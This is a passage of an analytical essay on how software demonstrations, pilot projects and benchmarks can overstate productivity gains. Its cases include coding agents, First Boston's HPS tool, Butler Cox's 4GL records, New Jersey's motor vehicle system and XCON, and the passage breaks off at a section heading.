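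In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) observed that even a tenfold improvement in coding brought only modest gains across the whole process. They then built agents to choose what to improve, test the changes and handle faults in running systems. They report three times the engineering efficiency of coding agents alone, across tens of code repositories. But they chose tasks with a goal that a computer can measure, such as making a database answer faster, so much of the deciding was already done. They still describe review as mostly unsolved.

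Producing code faster may also speed up decisions about what to build. Brooks thought customers could not fully specify a modern system until they had tried some versions of it, so he recommended quick prototypes. Parnas wrote that designers often cannot settle the requirements until they can "play with the system". If an agent can build four versions of an order screen in a morning, the wholesaler's clerks can try them all the same day and find the missing credit rule. This is the best reply to Brooks because it uses his own remedy for the essential difficulty. But the clerks need time to try each version, and a prototype usually leaves out the errors and exceptions that a finished system has to handle.

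*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models how much human effort remains when agents do most of the work. It treats a task as many small decisions. A person has to specify those that the agent cannot infer and check the output. In one simulation, specifying a decision takes one unit of effort and checking it takes 0.05. The person's effort per decision is 1.05 units if the agent infers nothing, 0.15 if it infers 90% of what the person wants, and 0.06 if it infers 99%. Liang stresses that effort still doubles when the task doubles in size. But at 0.06 units per decision, one person can handle more than seventeen times as many decisions as at 1.05, so gains can be very large even if human effort remains the bottleneck. The effort values are assumptions, and the gain depends mainly on how well agents can infer what people want.

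### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that faster coding leaves the other stages as they were. If it adds extra work equal to a share *d* of the original project, the result becomes

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s* + *d*).

With *c* = 0.3 and *s* = 2, faster coding saves 15 hours in 100, so 15 extra hours of review or repair cancel the gain. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. If review took 10 of the 100 hours and review time grows in proportion to length, review now takes over 16 hours and the overall speedup falls from 1.18 to 1.09. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the pressure on reviewers at a company that had committed to doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

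If Naur is right, using an agent to write code has a less visible drawback. Programmers learn how a system works partly by writing it. If an agent writes it, they have to gain that understanding some other way, or do without it until someone needs a change.

The formula also adds the stages together as if each began when the previous one ended. That is correct for hours of labour but not for delivery dates, because real workflows are not serial, as *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) points out. If a change waits three days for a reviewer, reducing the coding from two hours to one barely changes when users receive it.

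Finally, the formula compares two ways of doing the same work, but Rich and Waters expected cheaper programming to increase demand for software. A clerk who gets an agent to write a small stock report in twenty minutes might never have asked a programmer for one. There is no earlier project to compare it with, so the formula cannot be used to calculate a speed-up, even though the clerk now has a useful program.

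## The view that demonstrations test the wrong thing

Some critics doubt how much an audience can conclude from a demonstration when the presenters chose the work, even if the presenters are honest. Optimists and Frederick Brooks both accept that a demonstrated tool can do what the audience saw. Optimists expect its benefits to arrive late, and Brooks expected them to be small because coding is only part of the job.

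### Programs that existed only in part

One of the earliest versions of this criticism came from inside AI research. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976), who is not the McDermott who built R1, attacked bad habits that he admitted sharing. Paine (2009) summarises these habits in an article with the same title, and two of them are relevant to demonstrations.

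McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for the habit of naming part of a program after what the programmer hopes it will do. For example, a routine called "check credit" in the wholesaler's system might only test whether the customer owes anything. People who see the name, including the programmer, will tend to assume that the system does a proper credit check.

The other habit was to write version I of a program, work out its shortcomings, and then treat version II as already written. Other people then had less reason to build it. Tebbutt's hope that The Last One would eventually question users about their needs could have misled readers in this way, although he made clear that it was only a hope.

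McDermott called most of his colleagues "responsible people", and he believed that exploring weird ideas was the only way to make progress.

According to Schank's *Where's the AI?* (1991), almost all AI programs until the early 1980s were doctoral theses that supported an idea with a few examples, and many stayed unfinished because it was almost never anyone's job to finish them. The best known was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which obeyed typed English commands about toy blocks. Schank says that it worked on 31 examples, yet some people claimed it had solved the problem of natural language. He notes that a programmer could match 31 sentences to 31 responses in a day, so the examples alone could not show whether a program analysed English or looked up answers. People were impressed because they believed, as Winograd did, that SHRDLU's method would extend to other sentences. Schank had a competing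 approach to language, but he is just as frank about the limits of his own programs.

### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, gave this error its usual name. Performance is what a machine does in a particular demonstration, while competence is the wider ability we would expect of a person who did the same thing. One of his examples is a 2014 program that correctly labels a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also say where the baby is, and would not mistake a collage of body parts for a baby. The program could locate the baby only roughly, and could mislabel such a collage as a baby.

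Rodney Brooks's 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* describes a mistaken generalisation in two steps. People see a machine perform a task and think of the general competence a human who performed it would have. They then attribute that competence to the machine.

Inferring other abilities from a demonstrated one usually works for people because human abilities tend to go together. A programmer who can write a stock-control program can normally also explain it, repair it and question a foolish request. The Last One could write such a program but could not question the clerk's mistake about tax. Coding agents can often do all of these things, so the inference is safer for them than it was for program generators, although their strengths and weaknesses still differ from a programmer's.

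Those differences can also make people underestimate a machine. Brooks wrote in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that language models "cannot reason at all", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the FrontierMath scores Todd reported. Someone who watches a model fail at a child's puzzle may wrongly conclude that it is bad at mathematics. Testing each ability directly is safer than inferring its presence or absence from another ability.

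Readers can draw the same inference from benchmarks. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine benchmarks that appeared in the reports on three leading models as of October 2026. Of the eight with enough information to analyse, seven used a pass rate, the share of tasks that a tool completes acceptably, and only two came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure. For the others, the researchers had to infer a label such as "software development capability" from the tasks. They argue that a tool's success at implementing a described change does not show that it can understand requirements, design or maintain a system, or review code. They present this as a possible weakness and do not claim that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

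### Glass's review of promised breakthroughs

In *The Realities of Software Technology Payoffs* (1999), the software engineer Robert Glass looked for research that measured the benefits of seven technologies whose supporters had promised breakthroughs.

| Technology | What it involves | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Structured techniques | Systematic methods of analysis, design and programming | "Equivocal" results after ten years of use; a modest advantage for structured design in a later study |
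| 4GLs | High-level languages, mostly for databases and reports | Development between 15% faster and 90% slower than with COBOL in one study; a quarter to a fifth of the effort in another |
| CASE tools | Software that supports design and other development work | A net saving of 9% in one study; gains of 40% and 128% on two projects in another; average gains of about 10% in a survey |
| Formal methods | Mathematical specification and proof | A 9% reduction in development cost, in the only study with firm figures |
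| Cleanroom | Programmers verify their code without running it, and other people test it | 91% of errors removed before the first test; productivity up 70% in two smaller studies, but not on a large project |
| Capability Maturity Model | A five-level rating of how an organisation manages software work | Effort reduced by a factor of 5.7 in companies that rose from level 1 to level 3; in another study, a median productivity gain of 35% a year |
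| Object orientation | Programs built from units that combine data with operations on it | A strong endorsement from a NASA laboratory, which had adopted it together with a new language and heavy reuse of code |

Glass concluded that benefits were typically between 5% and 70%, averaging around 20 to 25%. Supporters had promised "orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold.

The average is only a rough guide, because it combines opinion surveys with measured projects and gains in productivity with gains in quality. The two results for the Capability Maturity Model may also disagree less than they seem to. A gain of 35% a year, if it continued, would multiply productivity by 5.7 in just under six years, so the results would agree if companies took about that long to rise two levels.

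The results for 4GLs are the most useful for judging demonstrations. The researchers attributed the wide range of these results to differences in what each language could do. COBOL could handle any business problem, but a given 4GL suited only some. A demonstration on a suitable problem would therefore have shown accurately how well the 4GL handled that problem, but it would have been a poor guide to how well the 4GL handled others.

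Glass's review shows that measured gains were much smaller than promised, but it cannot show why. Small gains would also be expected if Brooks is right about essential difficulty. An early dip like the one in the J-curve is another possible cause, and Glass warned researchers to allow for it.

### Choosing favourable tasks

Demonstrations can mislead in five ways, the most obvious being that presenters choose tasks that suit the tool. They often have good reasons for this, since a small, self-contained program is easier to fit into a half-hour meeting than a change to a twenty-year-old payroll system. Pilot projects, such as those at First Boston, can also be chosen to suit the tool. A reader should ask which tasks the presenters tried, including any they didn't show, who chose them, and how the tool performed on each type. It is better still if the buyer supplies the tasks.

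Short tasks are especially favourable. A tool that is right on 95% of tasks will succeed in 19 out of 20 demonstrations that consist of a single task. If a job needs ten such tasks in a row and failures are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a tool has a 95% chance of getting each task right, and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of completing twenty tasks in a row. To have a 90% chance of completing ten in a row, it would need about a 99% chance of getting each one right.

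A tool that succeeds at 95% of tasks will complete ten in a row about 60% of the time, if its failures are independent and nobody corrects them along the way. The share of ten-task jobs free of errors could be as high as 95% if the failures all fall in the same few jobs, for example because the tool cannot handle one old file format, or as low as 50% if no job contains more than one failure. An agent that detects and repairs four out of five of its errors raises its success rate per task from 95% to 99%, and its rate for ten in a row from 60% to 90%. Only trials on complete jobs can establish how often agents repair their errors.

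### Showing the best of several attempts

A presenter may run a tool several times and show the run that worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, a tool that fails 70% of the time has an 83% chance of producing at least one successful example (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). With ten attempts, the chance is 97%.

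Repeated attempts at one task may not be independent, though. A tool with an average success rate of 30% might always succeed on three tasks in ten and always fail on the other seven, in which case extra attempts would not help.

Making several attempts works well if a computer can reliably pick out the correct result, because the user then pays only for the extra computing. If a person has to check each attempt, the checking time counts too. At a 30% success rate, it takes 3.3 attempts on average to get one success. If each check takes 20 minutes, the user spends about 67 minutes checking for every usable result. That is worthwhile if writing the program by hand would take two hours, but not if it would take half an hour. To judge a demonstration, a reader needs to know how many attempts there were, who or what picked the winner, and how often the first attempt succeeded.

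### Leaving out human work before and after

The audience at a demonstration sees only part of the work. Somebody has usually tidied the request, set up the computer and found suitable data beforehand, and somebody may have to correct the result and fit it into an existing system afterwards.

Schank's own programs are an example. In 1976 his students built SAM, which could summarise, translate and answer questions about a few newspaper stories. Its faster successor, FRUMP, covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on about 75% of the stories within them. The part of the US Defense Department that had paid for FRUMP wanted to use it, so the laboratory hired people to add knowledge, but after a year the program was only slightly more robust. Schank then started a company, which built ATRANS, a narrower program that read banks' money-transfer messages. Banks did use it, but building it took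 about thirty work-years on top of the earlier research, including a great deal of work on details such as abbreviations of bank names.

Human work can also continue during everyday use. Rodney Brooks observes that in most successful AI deployments, a person makes up for the system's limitations. For instance, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner frees it when it gets stuck, and the user of a search engine picks the useful result from a list. These products are still worth having, but someone who ignored the person's contribution would overestimate what the machine could do alone.

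A reader needs a record of the time everyone spent between the first request and the accepted result, including time spent instructing and correcting the tool during the run. Viewers of the launch video for the coding agent Devin needed the same information.

### Accepting results on a weak check

A check is weak if a wrong result could easily pass it. An audience that sees a new program print a sensible invoice has checked one ordinary case. It hasn't seen what the program does when a customer is over the credit limit or returns half an order. Automatic checks can have similar gaps. Researchers found that incorrect repairs to programs passed weak test suites.

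The rule for passing matters as much as the tests. Vibe Code Bench, one of the benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues examined, asks for complete web applications and tests them with 964 sequences of browser actions. A sequence passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The sequences average between ten and eleven steps, so a typical one can pass with one failed step. That may not matter if the step only changes a colour, but it does if the step takes a payment. FrontierCode is stricter and scores a task at zero if the solution fails any requirement marked as essential. Each project's maintainers set its requirements, although a language model judges whether some of them are met.

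A reader should ask who wrote the check used in a demonstration, whether that person had already seen the solution, and which kinds of wrong answer the check would catch. Presenters can also run the check on deliberately faulty programs and report how many pass.

### Comparing with a poor baseline

How much faster a tool is depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a report program takes ten hours to write by hand in COBOL and two with a new generator, which makes the generator five times faster. If the company already has a 4GL in which the same report takes three hours, the generator is only 1.5 times faster than what its programmers would otherwise use.

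Glass found a subtler case in the research on Cleanroom, a method that included formal verification, in which programmers prove that their code meets its specification. In the second and third studies, programmers could instead use rigorous inspection, reading the code closely and systematically. Inspection worked just as well, and many other studies had already found that it could remove over 90% of errors. Cleanroom did much better than ordinary testing, but a team that already inspected its code carefully would have had little reason to expect the same improvement.

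The NASA work on object orientation has a related problem. The laboratory introduced three changes together, so its results cannot show the effect of each one alone. A better test would compare the tool with the best method the team could realistically use, involve people with similar skill and practice, and provide evidence that only the tool differed.

### Incentives and sponsorship

These mechanisms can all operate even when nobody makes money from the tool. Winograd was a researcher who believed in his method, and a student with a thesis to finish has good reason to show the example that works. Vendors have an additional incentive because a favourable result helps sell the product. Some also hide the human work involved. Rodney Brooks describes shops without checkouts in which remote workers watched videos of each customer to work out what was in the basket. Asking for a full record of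 human work would reveal that work whether the company had concealed it or just forgotten to mention it.

Reviewers have found that drug trials sponsored by manufacturers report favourable results more often than other trials. It is reasonable to expect a similar pattern in software, but not to assume that the effect is the same size. Simply comparing sponsored and independent software studies could mislead, because the maker may test its newest version with trained users while independent researchers test last year's version with beginners. The maker could then find a larger benefit without any bias. A fair comparison needs the same version, similar users and similar tasks, preferably with an analysis plan published in advance.

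One pair of results in Glass's review goes against the expected direction. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, which created the Capability Maturity Model, reported the gain of 35% a year, while a study from outside the institute reported the factor of 5.7. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them reveals little about sponsorship in general, but knowing who sponsored a study is still no substitute for examining it.

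### When it is legitimate to pick the best result

Researchers can reasonably reply that they often want to know whether something is possible at all, and one real success answers that question. A correct proof of a theorem is still a proof if the previous ninety-nine attempts failed, and reporting only the average attempt would hide the discovery.

A demonstration can show that something is possible even if the presenter chose a favourable task, showed only the best attempt or used a poor baseline. Hidden human work and weak checks do weaken the claim, because a person may have supplied the crucial step or the result may be wrong. A presenter who claims only that something is possible should therefore still provide a record of the human help and a strong check of the result.

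Even a successful demonstration does not show how soon people can use the tool. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks argues that people make badly wrong predictions because they jump between the time scales of research and deployment. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and deployment has its own time scale. SAM, for instance, was a real success in 1976 because no earlier program had done what it did with news stories. By 1991 several banks were using its descendant, which could read only one kind of message.

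## Do results from small pilot projects hold in large ones?

A pilot project is a harder test of a tool than a half-hour demonstration, because people build a whole system with it and someone records the hours. But the organisation running the pilot still chooses the system and usually prepares the specification in advance. For program generators, 4GLs and CASE tools, the fullest record of what happened after the pilots comes from First Boston, a New York investment bank that tried a code-generating tool on three pilots and then on twenty production projects.

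### First Boston's tool and its three pilots

In 1986 the bank wanted trading software that would run split across personal computers, minicomputers and a mainframe. It surveyed the CASE tools on sale, found none that could produce such software and expected none for several years. So it committed $100 million to building its own tool, High Productivity Systems (HPS), and a new set of trading systems. *Measuring the Development Performance of Integrated Computer Aided Software Engineering (I-CASE)* (Banker and Kauffman, 1992) covers HPS from the pilots through its first two years in production.

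Developers wrote in HPS's own "rules language", and code generators translated it into COBOL, C or another language to suit each machine. HPS also stored what developers built, such as rules, screens and reports, in a central repository. One team could then call a rule that another had written, for example to calculate the interest due on a bond.

| Pilot | Function points | Team | Effort | Function points per person-month |
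|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales system | 373 | One developer | 6 weeks | 149 |
| Information system for executives | 1,509 | Seven developers | 918 hours | 175 |
| Trader's workstation | 1,389 | A team that had built the system before | 502 hours | 272 |

Capers Jones had estimated the American average for business systems at 8 function points per person-month, so even the slowest pilot looked more than eighteen times as productive.

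However, the pilots began at technical design, so the measured rates excluded the earlier work of planning, business analysis and functional design (deciding what the system must do for its users). Banker and Kauffman cut the rates by about 40% to allow for this. The retail developer's measured rate was 248 function points per person-month, and the table shows the rate after the cut.

That allowance assumes that the missing stages would take 40% of the total no matter how quickly the rest went. If HPS sped up construction but not planning, planning would take a much larger share. At Jones's average rate, the retail system would need about 47 person-months, of which the missing stages would take 40%, or 19. Adding the pilot's month and a half of construction gives about 18 function points per person-month instead of 149. A small system probably doesn't need 19 months of planning, so 18 is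 a pessimistic limit, but the true figure could still be far below 149.

The tasks also suited the tool. Whoever specified the executives' system deliberately included features that HPS was thought to support well. The team for the trader's workstation had already built a version in an older language at another financial institution, so its members started with an understanding of the program, which Naur considered the main product of programming. They also started with tested components for pricing financial instruments, although most investment banks would have had those too.

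In projects this small, one good day can change the result. The retail developer completed her last task, an enhancement of 26 function points, at 465 function points per person-month, even after the 40% cut. She was about to go on holiday, and the researchers did not regard that rate as normal.

Nobody built the same systems by older methods for comparison. The bank's project managers first estimated that even a less capable retail system would take ten weeks without HPS. They said it would take two years to match everything the HPS version did on all three kinds of machine. HPS made the work less than twice as fast by the first estimate and about seventeen times as fast by the second.

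### The first two years in production

The bank then used HPS to rebuild its core systems for processing trades. The twenty projects in the study made up nearly all the work with HPS in those two years. The researchers took the hours worked from the bank's labour records, counted function points from the documentation and rechecked the counts. They left out applications with poor records.

Staff at Seer Technologies gave the researchers access to the data on projects and managers' time, and the bank had a large investment to justify. But the researchers did the counting themselves, and they published poor results for the first year, when the thirteen projects averaged 15.6 function points per person-month, about a tenth of the retail pilot's rate.

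| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| On-line systems, function points per person-month | 32.1 | 135.4 |
| Batch systems, function points per person-month | 9.4 | 38.4 |
| On-line systems, reuse ratio | 2.95 | 4.11 |
| Batch systems, reuse ratio | 1.41 | 3.05 |

Part of the drop in productivity after the pilots came from the mix of systems being built. Eight of the thirteen first-year projects were batch systems, which process accumulated records in one run, often overnight, whereas the pilots consisted largely of screens and enquiries. The retail pilot was 4.6 times as productive as the on-line projects alone, meaning those for systems that respond to people at their screens.

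HPS was less complete for batch work than for on-line work. Its builders had started with on-line facilities because users would see the results early and because on-line systems cost more to write. In the second year they added ready-made components for passing data between machines and a "report painter" that let developers lay out a report and have HPS generate the code. Batch productivity quadrupled, exceeding the first year's on-line figure.

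The second year's on-line rate suggests a seventeenfold gain over Jones's average of 8. Banker and Kauffman took the comparison as a sign that such large gains were possible, but acknowledged that one tool at one site could support only limited conclusions. The national average is also a poor baseline because it covers companies with different staff, systems and ways of recording hours, and the study has no figures for First Boston before HPS. The bank's own managers expected the tool to double productivity over the whole life cycle for systems like the retail pilot. If they were right, the bank's older methods would already have been eight times as productive as the national average, which is hard to believe. Either the managers greatly underestimated HPS or the bank's function points were easier to deliver than the average company's.

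### How much of the gain came from reuse

The reuse ratio in the table is the number of objects that an application calls divided by the number of different objects that its developers built. A ratio of 4.11 means they built only 1/4.11, or 24%, of what the application used. Project managers and developers gave reuse most of the credit for the second year's results.

The figures only partly support them. If effort depended only on the number of objects a team had to build, productivity would rise in proportion to the ratio.

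| | Growth in reuse ratio | Growth in productivity | Growth that reuse leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-line systems | 1.4 times | 4.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Batch systems | 2.2 times | 4.1 times | 1.9 times |

Better tools, more practice and easier projects could all have contributed to the figures in the last column. The calculation is rough because objects differ in size. The ratio also counts every call, so a date calculation that one program calls seventeen times raises it as much as one that seventeen programs each call once. COBOL programmers had been calling their own subroutines repeatedly for years without a repository.

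Reuse explains even less of the difference between pilots and production. The trader's workstation had a reuse ratio of 3.35, lower than the on-line systems of year two, yet its developers were twice as productive. Apart from the existing pricing components, they used only objects they had built themselves a few weeks earlier, so they knew what each one did and where to find it.

On a large project, a developer must first find out that a suitable object exists, and HPS's keyword search covered only the objects' names. The developer must then trust the object, but the bank's rules discouraged this by making whoever first built an object partly responsible for how it performed in everyone else's applications. If a colleague asked to use an interest calculation in an unfamiliar setting, its owner had good reason to suggest that the colleague copy it, change the copy slightly and rename it. The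 colleague was then responsible for the copy, and the bank had two versions of the same calculation.

Banker and Kauffman recommended that an "object administrator" take over tested objects, so that the developers who built them no longer had to guarantee them. In later work with a colleague, they found that developers mostly reused objects that they or their own team had built. The retail pilot could not have shown any of this, because it had only one developer, who owned all the objects.

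### What 344 projects showed about 4GLs

The consultancy Butler Cox collected project records from companies that paid it to assess their productivity. Woodward (1989) analysed 344 of these projects in *Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members*. About 85% were from Britain and the rest from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. COBOL made up 62% of the code and 4GLs 10%, often within the same project. Among projects of 20,000 to 120,000 lines, those with a lot of 4GL code delivered functions about three times as fast as those with little. The difference was similar for smaller projects.

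The threefold figure was measured less directly than First Boston's results. Many of the companies did not count function points, so Woodward estimated them by multiplying the lines of code by a fixed factor for each language. A thousand lines counted as 10 function points in COBOL, 35 in a 4GL called Ideal and 70 in Telon, which generates COBOL. An average team wrote about 950 lines per person-month, which would count as 9.5 function points in COBOL and 33 in Ideal, regardless of what the programs did.

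The records show that teams with a lot of 4GL code produced each line at least as efficiently as other teams. The gain is real if a line of 4GL does as much as the factors assume, but if a team wrote long-winded 4GL programs, the method counts functions that the team's users never received. The more direct comparisons with COBOL in Glass's review differed too widely to establish whether the gain is real.

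Even a true threefold gain on new systems would have raised a whole department's productivity by less than that. Woodward observed that the companies used 4GLs well for new systems, but that the need to maintain older ones offset the benefit. In a hypothetical department that spends 30 of every 100 hours on new systems and 70 on maintenance, tripling the speed of new work would save 20 hours, so the department would do the same work 1.25 times as fast. The share of work done with 4GLs hardly changed between 1986 and 1988, and the average delivery rate fell from nearly 15 function points per person-month to just under 13.

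Woodward attributed the fall to companies putting more people on projects to finish them sooner, which led to more communication, mistakes and supervision. The formula behind the records, which was fitted to past projects, estimates that a typical 40,000-line project takes 25 person-months of effort if the main stage lasts twelve months, but 115 if that stage is cut to eight. If these estimates are even roughly right, rushing a project could waste more effort than a 4GL saved.

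It is less clear whether size itself slows a project down. Function points per person-month fell as projects grew in a larger American database, but rose among Butler Cox's clients. Many of the clients' small projects were changes to old systems, which are slow work, and the selection rules probably exaggerated the rise. A project had to take at least ten person-months and four months of elapsed time in its main stage, so the analysis excluded small systems that teams finished quickly, and would have excluded all of First Boston's pilots.

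### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Butler Cox's main measure was a productivity index that combined lines of code, effort and elapsed time. A rise of one point meant about 30% less effort for a typical project. RPG, an older language of the same generation as COBOL, scored best on this index, and Ideal scored worst. When output was counted in function points, projects using Ideal were above average. If the conversion factors hold, a team could spend three times as long on each line of Ideal as on a line of COBOL and still deliver more.

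Supporting tools change places in the same way. The average project delivered 13 function points per person-month.

| Tool | What it does | Line-based index, compared with projects of similar size | Function points per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen painter | Generates code from screens that the developer lays out | Nearly 1 point higher | 21 |
| Analyst workbench | Supports analysis and design | Slightly lower | 19 |
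| Enquiry generator | Generates code for looking up records | More than 1 point lower | 9 |
| Report writer | Generates code for reports | Over half a point lower | 6 |
| Programmer workbench | Supports writing and changing code | Higher | 4 |

Programmer workbenches did well on the index but poorly on function points, and neither result is a safe basis for deciding whether to buy them. Teams mostly used them to change large old systems written in traditional languages, where any tool would have delivered few new functions. Teams used analyst workbenches mainly on small new systems with a lot of 4GL code, which may explain those tools' good result.

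Projects that used tools scored nearly a point lower on the index than projects that did not. Data dictionaries, which keep a central description of a company's data, and testing tools were both associated with lower scores. Screen painters were the clearest exception, as they did well on both measures. Woodward warned that it would be "very unwise" to condemn the tools on this evidence. Companies may have chosen them for difficult projects or trained people badly, and the records could not show whether a tool produced systems that fitted the business better or were easier to maintain. The results are still evidence against any supplier's promise that just installing such a tool will make an ordinary team more productive.

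A shorter schedule also raises the index, so the 40,000-line project gets the same score whether it takes 25 person-months over a year or 115 over eight months. At COBOL's conversion factor, the team that takes a year delivers 16 function points per person-month, and the team that takes eight months delivers 3.5.

### New Jersey's motor vehicle system

None of these measures includes how fast the finished program runs. At New Jersey's Division of Motor Vehicles, that speed mattered more than any savings in development.

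In 1983 New Jersey hired the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, without competitive bids, to build a system for licences, registrations, traffic violations and related payments. The contract was limited to $6.5 million. The firm wrote the system in Ideal, a product of Applied Data Research (ADR). John Singel, the firm's technical adviser on the project, described Ideal programs as relatively easy to maintain and fairly easy to change. He and a colleague testified under oath in the New Jersey Assembly Law, Public Safety and Defense Committee's *Public Hearing* (1985).

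According to Singel, the work went smoothly until about the end of October 1984, when an ADR engineer said at a meeting that response times might suffer with a lot of terminals. When asked what "a lot" meant, the engineer mentioned trouble at around 80 terminals on another job, which used a smaller computer. Nobody on that job had tried more. By the time of the meeting, about half the programming for New Jersey was complete and at least another quarter was under way.

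Price Waterhouse brought forward a stress test. With 40 terminals the results were only fair, which the team traced to keeping all the system software on one storage device and connecting all the terminals through one line. After the team fixed both problems, the test ran well, and the team extended it to 70, 110 and finally about 150 terminals. Signing on was slow, but the testers accepted the delay because each operator would face it only once a day. In at least one test the system handled nearly as many transactions as the division expected in real use.

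The test was misleading because Ideal was much more sensitive to the number of terminals than to the number of transactions. In the tests, operators entered transactions as fast as they could. To use invented figures, 150 operators entering six transactions a minute each produce the same total, 900 a minute, as 900 clerks entering one each. If every connected terminal uses some of the computer's capacity even while its clerk is talking to a motorist, the computer can handle the 150 operators but not the 900 clerks.

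The firm installed the system in ten stages between January and June 1985. That autumn, De Masters reported in the *Asbury Park Press* that the system responded slowly and could not support enough terminals, and that 1.4 million transactions had not yet been entered. A state lawyer called Ideal "grossly inadequate" for the job. Drivers could hold a valid registration while the police computer still showed the old record.

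The team could fix the system while keeping part of it in Ideal. By early October it had rewritten in COBOL two major programs that updated registrations and titles, and was testing them. About twenty people were rewriting other overnight programs, which the firm expected to finish by mid-November. Singel explained that perhaps six of a hundred overnight programs would use 90% of the machine's time, so cutting a ten-hour program to two hours would help enormously. A two-minute program could stay in Ideal, which was easier to maintain, because cutting it to one minute would achieve almost nothing. Meanwhile, the state's computer office had built a link that let the police search the waiting transactions as well as the main files.

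The parties disagreed about what the division had known. Robert Kline, its acting director and project manager, said that nobody there knew the system would fail until it was all in place in July. Singel replied that the firm had sent the division monthly reports and had told it about the slow sign-on. A letter of 8 January 1985 set out other ways to introduce the system. The two accounts are at least partly compatible, since an official could read about a slow sign-on without realising that the whole system was in danger.

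According to press reports cited by the committee's chairman, ADR maintained that it had warned both Price Waterhouse and the state against Ideal. Singel denied that Price Waterhouse had received any warning before the engineer's remark. The firm accepted the job of fixing the system. By then the state had paid it almost $5.5 million, some of it for work outside the original contract. Two official reports followed in 1986, the New Jersey Assembly Law, Public Safety and Defense Committee's *Report on the investigation into the contract* in January and the New Jersey State Commission of Investigation's *Report of the State of New Jersey Commission of Investigation* in June.

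### Which part of the gap closed with experience

At First Boston, production work for on-line systems, the kind that the pilots most resembled, largely caught up with the pilots as people learned to use the tool.

| Pilot | Compared with on-line projects in year one | Compared with on-line projects in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Retail sales system | 4.6 times as productive | 1.1 times |
| Information system for executives | 5.5 times | 1.3 times |
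| Trader's workstation | 8.5 times | 2.0 times |

The retail pilot was therefore a good guide to the second year but not the first. Most of the benefit came after the first twelve months, because the repository took time to fill, developers had to learn to search it, and HPS at first lacked facilities that it later gained.

This fits the J-curve, but without a figure from before HPS, nobody can tell whether productivity first fell. The second year also had only seven projects, and they were different applications from those of the first year, so some of the apparent learning may have come from easier work. The bank had no batch pilot, so there is no way to tell how far batch systems fell short of expectations.

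The researchers saw rates above 200 in the pilots but never in production. Few teams consist entirely of people who have built the same system before, and practice with a tool doesn't give them that experience. Developers on large projects also have to agree on designs and find each other's work, which a single developer never has to do. An object administrator might have reduced this extra work but not eliminated it.

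Butler Cox's records suggest that knowing the application matters more than knowing the tools. Teams with more than three years' experience of similar systems scored 15.6 on the productivity index, over half a point better than other projects of the same size. Teams with more than three years' experience of software tools scored 13.8, which was 1.4 points below teams with one to three years. Few projects had staff with long experience of similar systems, and teams with long experience of tools may have been working on older and more awkward software. Even so, these figures show little sign of the steady improvement with practice that First Boston's second-year results seem to suggest.

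More practice would have made the New Jersey programmers faster at writing Ideal, but it would not have increased the number of terminals Ideal could support. The team could make up that shortfall only by using another language for the programs with the heaviest load. A trial with a few small programs and several hundred connected terminals, most of them idle, could have exposed the problem before anyone wrote the rest of the system.

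## Does the saving survive years of upkeep?

First Boston's figures cover two years of production, but companies often keep business software for a decade or more. If a tool makes a program quick to write but hard to change, the owner can lose the early saving later. Work on older systems can also offset what a tool saves on new ones, as it did with 4GLs at Butler Cox's clients.

One of the longest records of upkeep comes from R1, later renamed XCON, the expert system that configured computers at Digital Equipment Corporation. Supporters of expert systems expected specialists to state their knowledge as rules, so that a program would need little conventional coding. A report from Maxa Press argued that expert systems could computerise "previously unprogrammable" tasks, and gave XCON as a leading example.

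### How XCON's rules worked

Digital let its customers choose from a large number of options instead of a few standard models, so most orders posed a new configuration problem. The company had tried several times to write a program for the job and failed each time. McDermott blamed the amount of detailed knowledge involved and the fact that specialists could explain what was wrong with a bad configuration when they saw one but could not list all the exceptions in advance. He doubted that a conventional program could absorb so many later additions.

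He had some evidence for this. For two parts of the task, the specialists insisted they had told him everything, so he wrote ordinary routines instead of rules. The specialists were wrong, and his team later replaced the routines with about 25 rules.

The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of course notes, reproduces a rule for putting a disk drive into a cabinet. The rule has fourteen conditions and five actions. In shortened form, it applies if:

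- XCON is at the stage of mounting equipment in containers, and the computer is not one of five listed models;
- a certain type of disk drive still needs a place, and XCON has already assigned it a controller;
- no drive of the same type with a controller closer to the processor is still waiting;
- the other cabinets have no unused disk spaces;
- an empty disk cabinet is available, with its top space free.

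XCON then marks the drive as configured and the space as taken, records which controller and cabinet the drive belongs to, and adds labels to the diagrams for the technicians. It uses other rules to choose the exact cable.

Several rules can match at once. If one rule uses all the facts that another uses, plus others, the system picks the more specific rule. A developer can therefore leave a general rule in place for ordinary orders and add a narrower one for an exception. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step. R1 didn't have to explore them all, because with enough knowledge it could place the components in a sequence that never required undoing a step.

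This design makes it easy to add a rule, but the rule's effect may be hard to predict. A rule that is slightly too general can apply to orders its writer never considered, and people may not notice until a technician receives a strange diagram.

### Accuracy before and after release

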